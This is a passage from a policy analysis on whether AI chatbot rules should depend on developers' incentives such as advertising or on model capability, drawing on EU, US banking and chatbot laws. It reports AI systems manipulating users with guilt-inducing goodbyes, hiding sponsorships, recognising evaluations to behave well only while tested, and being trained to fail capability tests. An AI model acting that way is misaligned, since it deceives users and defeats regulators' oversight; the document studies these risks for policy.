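They also affect existing products differently. A more capable model usually arrives as a new release, and the old one stays about as dangerous as it was, though better tools or longer reasoning can make it more capable. A change of business model applies at once to everything the developer runs, as on 9 February, when the model, the users and their habits were the same as the day before.

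OpenAI can also choose adverts using conversations from before ChatGPT had advertisers. Users can switch this off and delete the data that OpenAI holds for advertising, but only if they know to do so. A tier that begins when a developer changes how it earns money could protect earlier conversations if its duties covered them, for example by requiring consent before the company used them for a purpose that did not exist when the user wrote them.

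The exception is a model whose weights the developer has published, because how the developer earns money no longer affects copies on other people's computers.

A late decision is easier to repair when a company has started showing adverts than when it has published a model's weights. The company can take its adverts down, and a regulator can order it to delete the profiles it built from them, although someone who acted on a slanted answer may already have lost money. Nobody can recall published weights. Duties that depend on capability therefore have to start before release, while duties that depend on advertising can start with the first advert, provided that the regulator has had time to record how the chatbot answered without adverts.

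## How a regulator could establish intent or incentives

Outsiders can see ChatGPT's adverts, but not a bonus scheme that rewards longer conversations or the score that engineers use to train a chatbot. A regulator that sorts developers by incentive has to find such facts inside firms that would rather stay in a lower tier, and proving intent is even harder.

### Six kinds of evidence

Evidence about a developer's motives ranges from its public statements to its staff's internal communications. The table lists the kinds of evidence from weakest to strongest.

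| Evidence | What it shows | Who can see it | How a firm could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | How the firm wants people to see the product | Everyone | Write a different description |
| Corporate form | Whose interests the directors must consider | Everyone, through public filings | Adopt a form whose duties outsiders can't enforce |
| Share of revenue by source | Who pays the firm | Everyone if the firm is listed, otherwise its investors and the tax authorities | Move the income or relabel it |
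| Staff pay and targets | What managers reward | Employees, and the public for a listed firm's top executives | Reward something that rises with the unwanted result |
| The measure a product is optimised for | What engineers push the product towards | The engineers and their managers | Switch to a closely related measure |
| Internal documents | What people knew and wanted | Employees, whistleblowers, and courts that order disclosure | Avoid writing things down |

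A stated purpose is weak evidence because a developer can easily change it. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, give the example of vendors who disguise stalkerware, software for secretly monitoring someone else's phone, as a way to track children. Public statements are more useful as evidence of deception. If a developer promises not to optimise its chatbot for time spent and does so anyway, a consumer-protection agency can sue it for deception without proving anything else about its motives.

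A firm has to file papers to change its corporate form, so at least the date of the change is public. But a regulator can learn from the form only what directors may do, since a public benefit corporation can pursue profit as hard as any other company.

Revenue is the first item in the table that is risky to fake. Auditors check a listed company's accounts, and executives who falsify them can go to prison. The accounts show who pays but not always what for, so a regulator would also need the contracts. A shoe brand's $10 million might buy labelled banners or a favourable mention in answers. Revenue also appears later than the incentive to earn it. ChatGPT earned nothing from adverts in 2025, but a company planning to sell them the next year already had a reason to build a large audience of frequent users.

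A regulator can examine a company's pay schemes and staff targets to find pressures that aren't apparent from how it makes money. In 2016 American authorities fined Wells Fargo $185 million because its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, had opened as many as two million accounts that customers had not asked for. Its rivals made money in much the same way, so a rule based on business models would have treated them all alike. Regulators already know how to examine bonus schemes. EU investment law, for example, forbids firms from paying or assessing staff in ways that conflict with the firm's duty to clients.

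The measure a product is optimised for is better evidence of incentives than how employees are paid, because it affects the product whether or not any employee wants the result. A firm can rename the measure, but its decisions are harder to disguise. Suppose a developer says it optimises for user satisfaction, and a regulator asks for the record of the last 40 changes it tested. The developer kept 16 of the 20 changes that lengthened conversations and 4 of the 20 that shortened them. People may talk longer to a better chatbot, so this alone doesn't prove much. The regulator could then look at the changes that lengthened conversations but lowered users' ratings. If the developer kept most of those too, it was probably optimising for length.

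Internal documents, unlike financial accounts, can show that somebody knew about a harm and went ahead. The states and school districts suing Meta tried to use them this way. But such documents usually reach the authorities through a lawsuit, after the harm, and firms can make sure there is little to find. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco found that Google had failed to preserve employees' chat messages for an antitrust case brought by the games company Epic. The messages were set to delete after 24 hours by default.

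Relying on documents may also discourage cautious companies from studying harm, because a study that finds harm could later be used as proof of bad intent. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the same objection to capability triggers.

Internal documents are the best evidence for punishing a firm that meant to do harm, but they are a poor basis for a risk tier, which has to apply before a lawsuit brings them to light. Revenue figures and contracts suit a tier better because a regulator can demand them from every firm on a fixed date. The regulator could then use the record of what a firm optimises for to decide doubtful cases.

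### From "in order to" to "objective or effect"

European lawmakers changed their minds about whether the AI Act's ban on manipulative AI should depend on intent. The ban's wording changed substantially between the Commission's draft and the final version, which has applied since February 2025.

| | Draft of April 2021 | Law in force |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
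| Link to the distorted behaviour | "in order to materially distort" it | "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting it |
| Harm | Physical or psychological | Significant harm, which can be financial |

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read "in order to" as a requirement of intent. They predicted that the ban would have little practical effect, since few vendors would admit to wanting to distort anyone's behaviour. They thought the Commission's own examples "border on the fantastical." One was an inaudible sound that keeps lorry drivers at the wheel for longer than is safe, and another was a talking doll that leads a child into dangerous games.

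In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding the words about effect, along with manipulative and deceptive techniques. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2023), in *Regulating AI*, print both versions and propose a way to distinguish the added techniques. Deception gives people false information, while manipulation distorts how they reason about information that may be true. A chatbot that invents a discount deceives the customer, but one that pleads with a lonely customer to stay can manipulate them without saying anything false.

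According to the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, intent is now sufficient but not necessary for a ban to apply. The guidelines give the example of a chatbot built to encourage healthy habits. If it urges some users to exercise excessively without rest or water, and the provider has not taken suitable precautions, the ban can apply even though the provider did not intend the chatbot to do so.

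Goutbeek takes the word "purposefully" in the final text to mean that a regulator must prove intent. In its guidelines, the Commission says the word covers techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, whatever anyone intended. A court could side with Goutbeek and still give meaning to the words about effect by holding that a firm must choose a manipulative technique on purpose but need not intend the particular distortion that follows. The guidelines don't bind the courts, so the question remains open.

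Even on the Commission's reading, a regulator must show that the system used one of the listed techniques, that the technique materially distorted someone's behaviour or was capable of doing so, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely to result. The Commission also wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In the flight experiment, a customer who followed the biased advice paid about $750 extra. Whether that is "significant" harm is debatable, and a chatbot that nudged a million people towards a slightly worse brand of coffee would probably not violate the ban.

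Evidence of effects is also hard to collect. Goutbeek points out that European researchers who wanted to study how a chatbot affects psychiatric patients would have to classify it as a medical device, with the registration and approval that requires. The same patients can use the same chatbot at home without any of this. If a law required proof of effect instead of proof of intent, enforcing it would depend on studies that another law discourages.

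### Intended purpose and the disclaimer

Other parts of the AI Act do depend on a system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants could therefore call it a tool for comparing texts and add a line to its terms forbidding use in recruitment. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected vendors to get around the draft Act's ban on manipulation in a similar way, by selling general-purpose systems that customers could reconfigure.

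The Commission says providers should exclude banned uses in their terms and also build in "effective and verifiable measures" against misuse they can reasonably foresee. It is more lenient where a provider can't know how its customers use a system. A provider whose software can recognise emotions may rely mainly on its terms and instructions to keep employers from using it on their staff, but it has to act once it learns that an employer is doing so.

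Under the European Parliament and Council's 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a provider breaks the law if its system's intended purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent or sexual images of children. A provider also breaks the law if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An inspector can prove this second case by testing the system repeatedly and examining its safeguards, without needing the provider's internal emails. For users, the ban still depends on purpose, so generating such an image by accident is not an offence. The different rules make sense because it is often easier to establish intent from a user's request than from a provider's sales material.

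The same amendment gives companies more say over software inside products. Such software can fall into the high-risk tier if it performs a safety function, and the amendment's preamble leaves it to the provider to determine whether safety is part of the software's purpose. But the new definition also includes any component whose failure would endanger people's health, safety or property. Braking software that a firm described as a convenience feature would still meet the definition if its failure caused cars to crash.

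Goutbeek would base duties on how people actually use a chatbot, not on how its maker markets it. Many people who rely on a chatbot for emotional support began by using it for work, so a description written at launch might not mention companionship. His approach would require companies to hand over usage data, which they have little obligation to do now.

### How the Volcker Rule banned a purpose

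The United States has tested a rule based on purpose for longer in banking. The Volcker Rule, part of a 2010 law passed after the financial crisis, bars banks from trading for their own short-term profit (proprietary trading) but lets them trade to serve customers. The same trade can fit either description. If a bank buys $10 million of bonds on Monday and sells them on Thursday, it may have been holding them for customers who wanted to buy, or betting that the price would rise.

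The original ban on proprietary trading, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proprietary Trading* (2017), covered accounts that a bank used to trade "principally for the purpose of" short-term resale or of gaining from short-term price movements. Because regulators could not observe a trader's purpose directly, they presumed it was short-term if the bank held a position for fewer than 60 days, unless the bank could show otherwise (Gibson Dunn, 2019).

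In 2018 the regulators proposed replacing the purpose test with one based on how banks record a position in their accounts. The new test would have been easier to apply, but the regulators dropped it. Cleary Gottlieb's *Agencies Adopt Final Rule Implementing Key Elements of Volcker 2.0* says that the test would have included many positions that the ban was never meant to cover, such as some long-term investments.

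The 2019 final rule kept the purpose test only for banks that are not subject to special capital requirements for trading risk and do not choose to be treated as if they were. For other banks, coverage mainly depends on whether those requirements apply to the position or whether the bank is acting as a securities dealer. The regulators also replaced the old presumption with the opposite one. The law now presumes that a position held for 60 days or more is outside the purpose test, according to *Bulletin 2019-56* (2019) from the OCC, one of the bank regulators. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, objected in its *Volcker Rule Fact Sheet* (2019) that bank supervisors would now have to disprove this presumption with less paperwork from the banks.

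Commissioner Berkovitz complained that his fellow regulators had in effect abolished the intent test for most banks without proposing to do so (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on Volcker Rule Amendments*). That slightly overstates the change, because the capital test contains its own test of short-term intent, which works much like the old one (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Volcker Rule*, 2019). The phrase "principally for the purpose of" also remains in the current regulations (eCFR, *Prohibition on proprietary trading*).

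The Volcker Rule kept its test of purpose because regulators found no accounting measure that separated banned trades from permitted ones. Its 60-day presumption seems the most useful part for AI. The law could presume that a chatbot serves whoever pays its developer, and let the developer disprove this with its training and testing records. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, which holds the evidence. Regulators would still need inspectors who can understand those records, and most AI developers don't get regular visits from government examiners as American banks do.

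### A rule about what the software takes into account

In July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed another way to avoid having to establish intent. Its rule would have applied to stockbrokers and investment advisers that use predictive software when they deal with investors. A conflict of interest would have existed whenever the software took the firm's own interest into account. Firms would have had to test their software for such conflicts and eliminate or neutralise the effect of any that put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's. Telling investors about the conflict would not have been enough.

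A trading app that earns money on every trade might use software to work out which notifications make people trade more often. Under the SEC's proposal, a regulator could have asked whether the software considered the firm's income from trades when it chose notifications. The regulator would not have needed evidence, such as an email, that a manager hoped customers would trade recklessly.

The financial industry objected that the SEC's proposed definition was broad enough to cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and that most business software takes the business's interests into account in some way. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with more than a dozen others from the previous administration, so the test was never tried in practice.

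The objection about spreadsheets has some merit, but a rule for chatbots could be narrower. A regulator could check whether payments from third parties, or the time users spend, affect a model's instructions, its training score or the choice between versions. A company's files would contain a record of each of these effects. But if a developer trained a model only on clicks, and clicks happened to bring in advertising money, the rule would miss that the model served the firm's interest, because no file would mention revenue. The SEC's proposal would have had the same problem with notifications.

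### When nobody chose the behaviour

A chatbot may give a manipulative reply that nobody intended. For example, a model trained to bring users back the next day may learn to plead with people who say goodbye, although nobody told it to. The engineers may not know that this happens, and nobody can identify the part of the model responsible. A regulator may therefore be unable to establish intent as a court would with a salesman accused of misleading a customer, by asking what he knew and what he said to his colleagues.

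The Commission's guidelines describe two ways a model can learn to manipulate. It may pick up manipulation from training data that contains many examples of it, or from people's ratings of its answers, if manipulative answers earn better ratings. The ban covers both cases, but not manipulation that is "merely incidental", provided the company took appropriate precautions where significant harm was reasonably likely. A regulator therefore has to look more at what the company did to prevent foreseeable harm than at what it wanted.

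Intent is easier to establish when there are dated test results. Suppose that in February a developer trains its chatbot using next-day user returns as a reward. In March its testers find that the chatbot answers 12% of goodbyes with a guilt-inducing reply, and in April the developer releases it unchanged. Nobody intended the behaviour in February, but somebody decided to accept it before the April release. Without the March test, the developer could truthfully say that it never knew, an excuse that a legal duty to test would remove.

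Testing can still miss the behaviour. Goutbeek cites a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, whose researchers posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT gave harmful advice within two minutes, but produced a detailed suicide plan only after 65 minutes, which a half-hour test would have missed. OpenAI has said that its safeguards work less well in long conversations. A chatbot may also behave worse in some of the EU's 24 official languages than in English, which dominates most training data. A company that tested only short English conversations could therefore get clean results without cheating.

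### Moving the adverts into an affiliate

Evidence of a firm's incentives that looks reliable can disappear when the firm reorganises. Suppose a developer earns $1 billion a year, $700 million from subscriptions and $300 million from adverts in its chatbot. A law puts it in a stricter tier because adverts bring in more than 25% of its revenue. The developer's owner then sets up an affiliate, a separate company under the same ownership, which sells the adverts and keeps the $300 million. The developer's own advert revenue falls to zero, but users still see the same adverts in the same chatbot.

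| Test | Does it still catch the developer? |
|---|---|
| Stated purpose or corporate form | No, and it did not before the move |
| Adverts above 25% of the developer's own revenue | No, the share falls from 30% to zero |
| Adverts above 25% of the whole group's revenue | Yes at 30%, unless the group has large businesses elsewhere |
| Any third-party payment for what this chatbot's users see, whoever receives it | Yes |
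| Staff bonuses that depend on advertising or time spent | Yes, if the owner leaves the bonuses alone |
| Time spent as the measure the chatbot is optimised for | Yes, if the engineers still use it |
| Internal documents | Yes, if somebody wrote down the reason for the move and a court obtains it |

Counting the whole group's revenue would not reliably fix this problem, because adding affiliates can lower a percentage. If the same owner also has a $9 billion business renting out computers, adverts fall to 3% of the group's revenue. California's SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue when it measures a developer's size, which works because adding affiliates can only raise a total. A firm can also escape a percentage test without reorganising. If subscriptions grew from $700 million to $950 million, adverts would fall to 24% of the firm's revenue, even though users saw as many adverts as before.

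The test for any third-party payment avoids both problems because it applies to one product, whichever company records the revenue. The developer could try to get around it by having the affiliate pay $270 million a year as a "technology licence". Its accounts would then show $970 million of revenue and no advertising revenue. But an inspector who read the contract would still find that advertisers were paying to reach the chatbot's users.

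The developer's owner could go further and sell most of the affiliate to outside investors, so that the two companies no longer shared an owner. If the new advertising company paid according to how many adverts users saw, the test would still apply. If it paid a fixed $270 million a year for ten years, the developer would gain nothing from an extra conversation until the contract ended, so most of the incentive would be gone. If the parties renegotiated the fee every year, more of the incentive would remain, because next year's fee would depend on this year's audience. A regulator would therefore have to read the renewal terms as well as the fee.

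Bank regulators have faced a similar problem with affiliates. Gibson Dunn explains that since 2019 the Volcker Rule's capital test has no longer applied to a company whose accounts are separate from those of an affiliate subject to the capital requirements. The purpose test still applies to companies the capital test does not cover. Keeping a vaguer test as a fallback reduces the gain from reorganising to avoid the precise one. An AI law could similarly use third-party payment as the main trigger and the measure a product is optimised for as the fallback.

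### Capability tests can fail too

An incriminating email is good evidence of a developer's intent, but failing to find one is poor evidence of innocence. Capability tests have the same limitation. A test that finds an ability proves that the model has it, but a failed test proves much less, because the testers may have prompted the model badly, given it too little time or left out a tool it needed. Capability is therefore harder to measure than defenders of capability tiers sometimes suggest when they argue that a regulator can measure what a model does but can only guess at motives.

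Capability tests can also be gamed, sometimes without the developer's help. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that learns to recognise evaluations and stops its undesired behaviour until they are over. Volkswagen did something similar deliberately. In 2015 it admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. A developer that wanted a lower tier could likewise train its model to do badly on the regulator's questions.

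Honest testers also make mistakes. Maier and colleagues describe a run in which the language model judging the replies also read the tested model's private reasoning. Because the word "sponsoring" appeared there, the judge counted the sponsorship as disclosed to the user. The run measured a concealment rate of 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study. The team could not have foreseen this problem from the published description of the method. By comparison, a company's audited revenue is rarely wrong by a factor of 30.

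A second laboratory can repeat a capability test on the same model, an advantage that most evidence of incentives lacks. Maier and colleagues found their errors because they had earlier results to compare with and could run everything again. To learn about a past bonus scheme, a regulator would have to inspect the company's files or rely on a whistleblower.

Whether tiers depend on incentives or capabilities, developers can avoid the stricter tier in ways that reduce risk, and a regulator should welcome this. A developer that stops taking advertisers' money has given up the incentive that put it there, and one that removes hacking material from its training data has made a less dangerous model. Moving adverts to an affiliate, or training a model to fail a test, lowers the tier without reducing the risk. A regulator can look for the affiliate in contracts and company registers, using skills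 that tax inspectors have had for decades. Researchers are still working out how to detect whether a model has been trained to fail a test.

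## Rules that combine capability and incentives

Every year, European bank supervisors examine how each large bank makes its money, and they score its business model as well as its capital. A few rules for software and AI also partly consider a developer's organisation or income. Lawmakers in Europe and America have begun to write rules about products that hold people's attention too strongly, but most of the newest ones depend on how a product works rather than on who pays for it.

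### Scoring a bank's business model

The European Central Bank supervises a little over a hundred of the euro area's largest banking groups. Its staff score each one from 1 (low risk) to 4 (high risk) on its business model, its governance, and the risks to its capital and its supply of cash. The overall score helps determine how much capital the bank must hold above the minimum that applies to every bank. If a worse score raises the extra requirement from 2% to 2.5% for a bank with €100 billion of risk-adjusted assets, that bank has to hold another €500 million of capital.

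The business model therefore supplements the capital rules. A bank with a slightly worse business model may have a slightly higher capital requirement, with no sudden jump at a threshold.

Supervisors judge a bank's business model by its expected returns. Under the European Banking Authority's guidelines, the model is viable if the bank can earn acceptable returns over the next 12 months, and the bank's strategy is sustainable if it can do so for at least three years. A bank that made steady profits by overcharging loyal customers might pass both tests, although supervisors can mark it down in another part of their assessment for the risk of fines and lawsuits.

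A similar score for AI developers would measure whether they were running out of money. This would be useful because a company with heavy losses has more reason to cut its testing short or to start selling adverts, as OpenAI did. But the most profitable advertising company would get the best score. Regulators could instead use the same method, examining confidential accounts and forecasts, to judge whether a developer profits at its users' expense. This takes a permanent team of examiners for each firm, which is realistic for ten frontier developers but hardly for a thousand companion apps.

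### Certifying the developer instead of the product

In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medical devices, began a pilot that assessed software developers before reviewing their software. The agency's ordinary review can take months, while a developer may update its software every few weeks. Under the pilot, the FDA would assess a company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture". A company that passed could sell its lower-risk software after a shorter review or none, and would share data on how the software performed. The nine participants included Apple, Samsung, Roche, Fitbit and a small start-up, Pear Therapeutics.

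The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that it would need new powers from Congress. American law required the agency to decide whether each device was safe and effective, and trust in the manufacturer could not replace that decision, a problem three senators had raised in 2018. The pilot was also voluntary, so the agency could not compel the companies to provide the information it wanted.

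The pilot failed on legal authority before anyone could find out whether good organisations reliably make good software, so its end is weak evidence against judging firms. A lawmaker who wanted to regulate AI developers this way would have to write the power into the statute at the start.

The FDA appraised competence, however, which can stay the same while incentives change. Google, which earns most of its money from adverts, completed its purchase of Fitbit in January 2021, midway through the pilot. Fitbit's engineers and quality checks may have been as good as before, but its owner now had a use for data about people's sleep and heart rates. The European Commission dealt with that conflict separately, allowing the purchase after Google promised that for ten years it would not use European users' Fitbit health data for its adverts.

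Pear Therapeutics filed for bankruptcy about seven months after the pilot ended. An appraisal of its safety culture would have given little warning of the bankruptcy, but a bank supervisor would have started by examining its accounts.

### When a free model starts to make money

Two duties in the EU's AI Act already depend on whether a developer earns money from its model. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases its model under a free and open-source licence, and publishes the weights and information about the design, is exempt from the first two.

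The Act's preamble withdraws the exemption from a provider that charges for the model or "otherwise" monetises it. Monetising includes selling technical support and using people's personal data for anything except improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability, so a provider can lose the exemption without charging anyone. Putting the model in a public repository does not by itself count as monetising it, and neither do transactions between very small firms.

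Capability takes priority over incentives, so a model in the systemic-risk tier gets no exemption, however generous its developer. Suppose a non-profit publishes a modest general-purpose model and gives everything away. It has two of the four basic duties. If it starts selling support, it has all four. If it uses more than 10^25 operations to train a much larger model, it has all four and the systemic-risk duties too, whether or not it ever sells anything.

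This clause is the nearest thing in AI law to a trigger based on income, but its purpose is limited. Lawmakers wanted to encourage sharing and saw less need to help sellers. The clause treats a firm that charges customers for answers to technical questions the same as one that mines users' private disclosures for advertisers, although only the second has much reason to exploit its users. The exact reach of the wording on monetisation is also uncertain because it is in the preamble, which guides courts but does not itself impose duties.

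### American laws on companion chatbots

New York passed the first American law specifically about chatbots in 2025, and California followed with SB 243. In 2026, legislators in 34 states proposed about 100 more bills, and 16 of them had become law by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026) by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science. JCOTS also examined two bills that Virginia had not yet passed.

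New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. California's covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and keeping up a relationship over many conversations. That is a capability test in a sense, though a small model can pass it. Neither definition mentions revenue, so a companion app falls under both laws whether its users or its advertisers pay for it.

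The duties are fairly light. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. California also prohibits sexually explicit conduct with users the operator knows to be minors, and requires operators to remind those users every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. Goutbeek reports that the average Character.AI user spends 93 minutes a day on the service, too little to trigger a reminder. The newer state laws mostly follow California's. Many focus on children partly because a White House order that discourages state AI laws makes an exception for child safety.

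Exemptions bring incentives back into these laws, perhaps by accident. Many of the laws exempt customer-service bots, workplace tools, smart speakers and video game characters. Some advocacy groups withdrew their support from SB 243 after industry representatives obtained exemptions of this kind, and JCOTS notes a concern that the long list might also cover mainstream chatbots. Companies have an incentive to describe their products in ways that qualify for an exemption.

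JCOTS suggests a law that would cover every chatbot but exempt developers that either demonstrate their safeguards in a risk assessment or build limits into the product. For example, an exempt chatbot might require a break after three hours of conversation, or might not remember earlier conversations. A company could seek the exemption for selfish reasons, but to qualify it would have to make the product less able to create dependence.

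The commission admits that there is little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population. It recommends legislation anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because mandatory reports would produce the missing evidence. It is also unclear whether such laws will survive in court, because Americans are still arguing about whether a chatbot's replies are protected speech. One federal bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, would prevent states from passing laws on the same matters.

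### Europe's two proposals

The European Commission proposed its KIDS Act on 17 September 2026 and its Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Neither is law yet, since the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions.

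The KIDS Act would cover both companion apps and general chatbots that minors can use. Providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies", and could not by default carry over information from a child's earlier conversations unless safety required it. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains why the first duty would be hard to apply. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say that it missed them and promise always to be there. Months of such messages might be harmful even though no single one looks it. The Act's article on chatbots does not expressly address training, the source of much of this behaviour.

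The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would apply more widely, to any trader that targets consumers in the EU. It would replace a 2005 directive that predates the attention economy. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Act's ban on manipulative interfaces would cover every trader that uses them, whatever its business model, and that the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

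A separate provision, Article 17, concerns features that encourage compulsive use. It covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks that reward regular use and certain interactions with AI, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). Companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. According to *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026), the duty applies to features designed, "or reasonably foreseen", to have this effect. It could therefore apply even where nobody intended the effect, if a sensible company would have foreseen it.

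Two other provisions of the proposal matter for chatbots. The first clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", as Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. A companion app that makes people feel guilty for saying goodbye would then be influencing a commercial decision even if nobody bought anything. The second bans any conduct that undermines compliance with the proposal's new digital rules, which would make it riskier for a firm to reorganise itself to avoid them.

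The off switch suits a video site better than a chatbot. A user can turn off autoplay with one setting, but a chatbot's flattery comes from its training and may appear in any answer, so the developer would have to offer a plainer version of the model. Also, few people change their settings. If one in twenty does, an off switch protects 500,000 of an app's 10 million users, while a rule that turns such features off by default would protect 9.5 million.

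The Commission considered that stricter rule and rejected it, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Firms' business models therefore affected the proposal, but as a reason to do less. Among consultation respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features to be opt-in. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the likely outcome to cookie banners.

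The proposal's limits on advertising are narrower still. It bans adverts based on profiling when the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when the profile uses specially protected data such as health records. In its impact assessment, the Commission had preferred a broader ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising does not include it. An advertiser might still target an adult whose profile suggests loneliness, if the profile uses no specially protected data.

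The table compares the triggers.

| Rule | What brings a firm or product under it | Type of trigger | Effect on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| European bank supervision | Being a large bank; the business model then affects the capital requirement | Size, then revenue | None |
| FDA pilot | Volunteering, then passing an appraisal of the organisation | Organisation | Only those that were medical software |
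| AI Act exemption | Earning money from an open model, or reaching the systemic-risk tier | Revenue or capability | Two extra duties for the underlying model's provider |
| New York and California laws | Ability or design to sustain a relationship | Design | Covers companions, with many exemptions |
| EU KIDS Act (proposed) | Access by minors; likely emotional dependence | Use and effect | Same duties for companions and general chatbots |
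| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | Features that foreseeably encourage compulsive use | Design and foreseeable effect | An off switch for certain AI interactions |

Campaigners often blame business models and then ask for rules about design. DSA Observatory (2026), a research project that follows EU platform law, traces addictive features to companies' need for engagement, yet in its brief on the Digital Fairness Act it asks the EU to blacklist particular practices. This is sensible because an inspector can see a streak counter or a guilt-inducing goodbye by opening the app, and the harm is the same if a subscription company is responsible. But a company whose income still depends on attention will look for a feature that isn't on the list. The Commission could extend the list of banned interface tricks without a new law, so it might keep up, but it would always be reacting to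 features already in use.

### Goutbeek's choice for providers

Goutbeek published his proposals in April, seven months before the Commission published its own. He would have used the Digital Fairness Act to directly restrict adverts in AI products that people use for emotional or therapeutic purposes. A provider could carry adverts only if it demonstrated that its product neither responds to therapeutic concerns nor simulates empathy. In a separate article, *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, he lists companions funded by advertising among the clearest candidates for an outright ban.

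His rule applies only to emotional products that are funded by advertisers. A recipe bot can keep its adverts because nobody confides in it, and a companion bot can still be warm if its users pay for it. The rule is much narrower than a tier for all advertising-funded developers, and it puts the burden of proof on the firm.

Compliance would be hard to prove. Many people would call it simulated empathy when a general assistant says it is sorry to hear about a bad day. The American laws also require the assistant to respond when someone mentions suicide, so the rule would have to permit a brief referral to a helpline. Even then, if 10 million users each sent an assistant one message a month about their mental health, and it answered 99% of them with only a referral, it would still give 100,000 therapeutic replies a month. A regulator would have to decide whether that complied with the rule.

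In practice the choice would probably force companies to remove adverts from large general assistants or split each assistant into two products. One might answer questions about recipes and flights and show adverts, while the other might talk about anything without them. People who can't pay could lose access to the second, which is the free-access objection again. A cheaper option is to keep adverts out of emotional conversations only. But a user who stays because of those conversations will see adverts in the others, so the company would still profit from the attachment.

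As a fallback, Goutbeek wants the EU to ban paid influence inside the answers themselves while no large company depends on the income. The proposal is strong because firms would lose no current income and the ban would address the payments with the strongest evidence against them.

His advertising rule doesn't cover subscription companions, but his proposed duty of care would. Providers would have to involve clinical experts, refrain from guilt-inducing replies and plan how users can move elsewhere when a companion closes down. To avoid these duties, a provider would have to discourage people from using its product for their health. He would also let researchers study chatbots that people already use for their wellbeing without treating the chatbots as medical devices.

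### Taxing adverts instead

A tax on advertising revenue changes the incentive without assigning any company to a tier. Austria has charged large companies 5% of their revenue from online adverts since 2020. Maryland passed a tax in 2021 with rates from 2.5% to 10%, depending on the company's worldwide revenue. In 2019 the economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on targeted adverts that would rise with a company's size, hoping platforms would switch to subscriptions.

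The chatbot described earlier spends 2 cents on each conversation and earns 5 cents from adverts, so the company gains 3 cents from each extra conversation. A 5% tax on the revenue cuts that gain to 2.75 cents, and a 50% tax cuts it to half a cent. The company stops profiting from extra conversations only when the tax reaches 60%. For a social network, an extra hour of attention costs almost nothing, so it stays profitable at any rate below 100%. At realistic rates, a tax would hardly change how a company designs a product it has already decided to fund with adverts.

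A tax on advertising revenue could affect whether a company chooses adverts or subscriptions. Suppose a company receives $20 a month per user in advertising revenue, of which $12 is profit, and could make a profit of $11.50 from subscriptions. A 5% tax on the advertising revenue costs it $1, which makes subscriptions the better choice. Few companies will find the two options so close in profit, and some can pass the tax on to advertisers. When Austria introduced its tax, Google added a 5% surcharge to adverts shown there.

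A tax has advantages over a tier. It is based on audited revenue, applies from the first taxable sale, and doesn't require anyone to prove what a chatbot was trained to do. Because it rises and falls with income, companies gain less by staying just below a threshold. But it applies equally to a banner ad under a recipe and a paid mention in a conversation about debt, and it doesn't reach subscription companies that profit from loneliness. It also gives a government a financial interest in the activity it is trying to discourage.

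Such taxes have also run into political and legal trouble. Canada dropped its digital services tax in 2025 to restart trade talks with the United States. American courts are wary of taxes that single out the press, and in 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax on advertising in newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. A tax could supplement conduct duties, but it can't require a developer to stop its chatbot from pleading with people.

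### Six developers

Six invented developers show where the different triggers go wrong.

- A university publishes a biology model that could help someone make a toxin. It earns nothing from the model.
- A large company offers a frontier assistant that is free to use and carries adverts.
- A start-up sells subscriptions to a companion app built on a small model, which it trains to bring users back.
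- A hobbyist runs a recipe bot on a small model, with labelled adverts beside the recipes.
- A frontier laboratory sells its model only to other businesses.
- A non-profit trains a frontier model and publishes the weights.

Four of the developers have models that could do serious damage in the wrong hands, so they should have capability duties such as testing and security. The developers of the assistant and the companion app have a large influence over their users and a reason to misuse it, so they should have conduct duties. The recipe bot's developer should have neither kind of duty. That makes 12 decisions, two for each developer.

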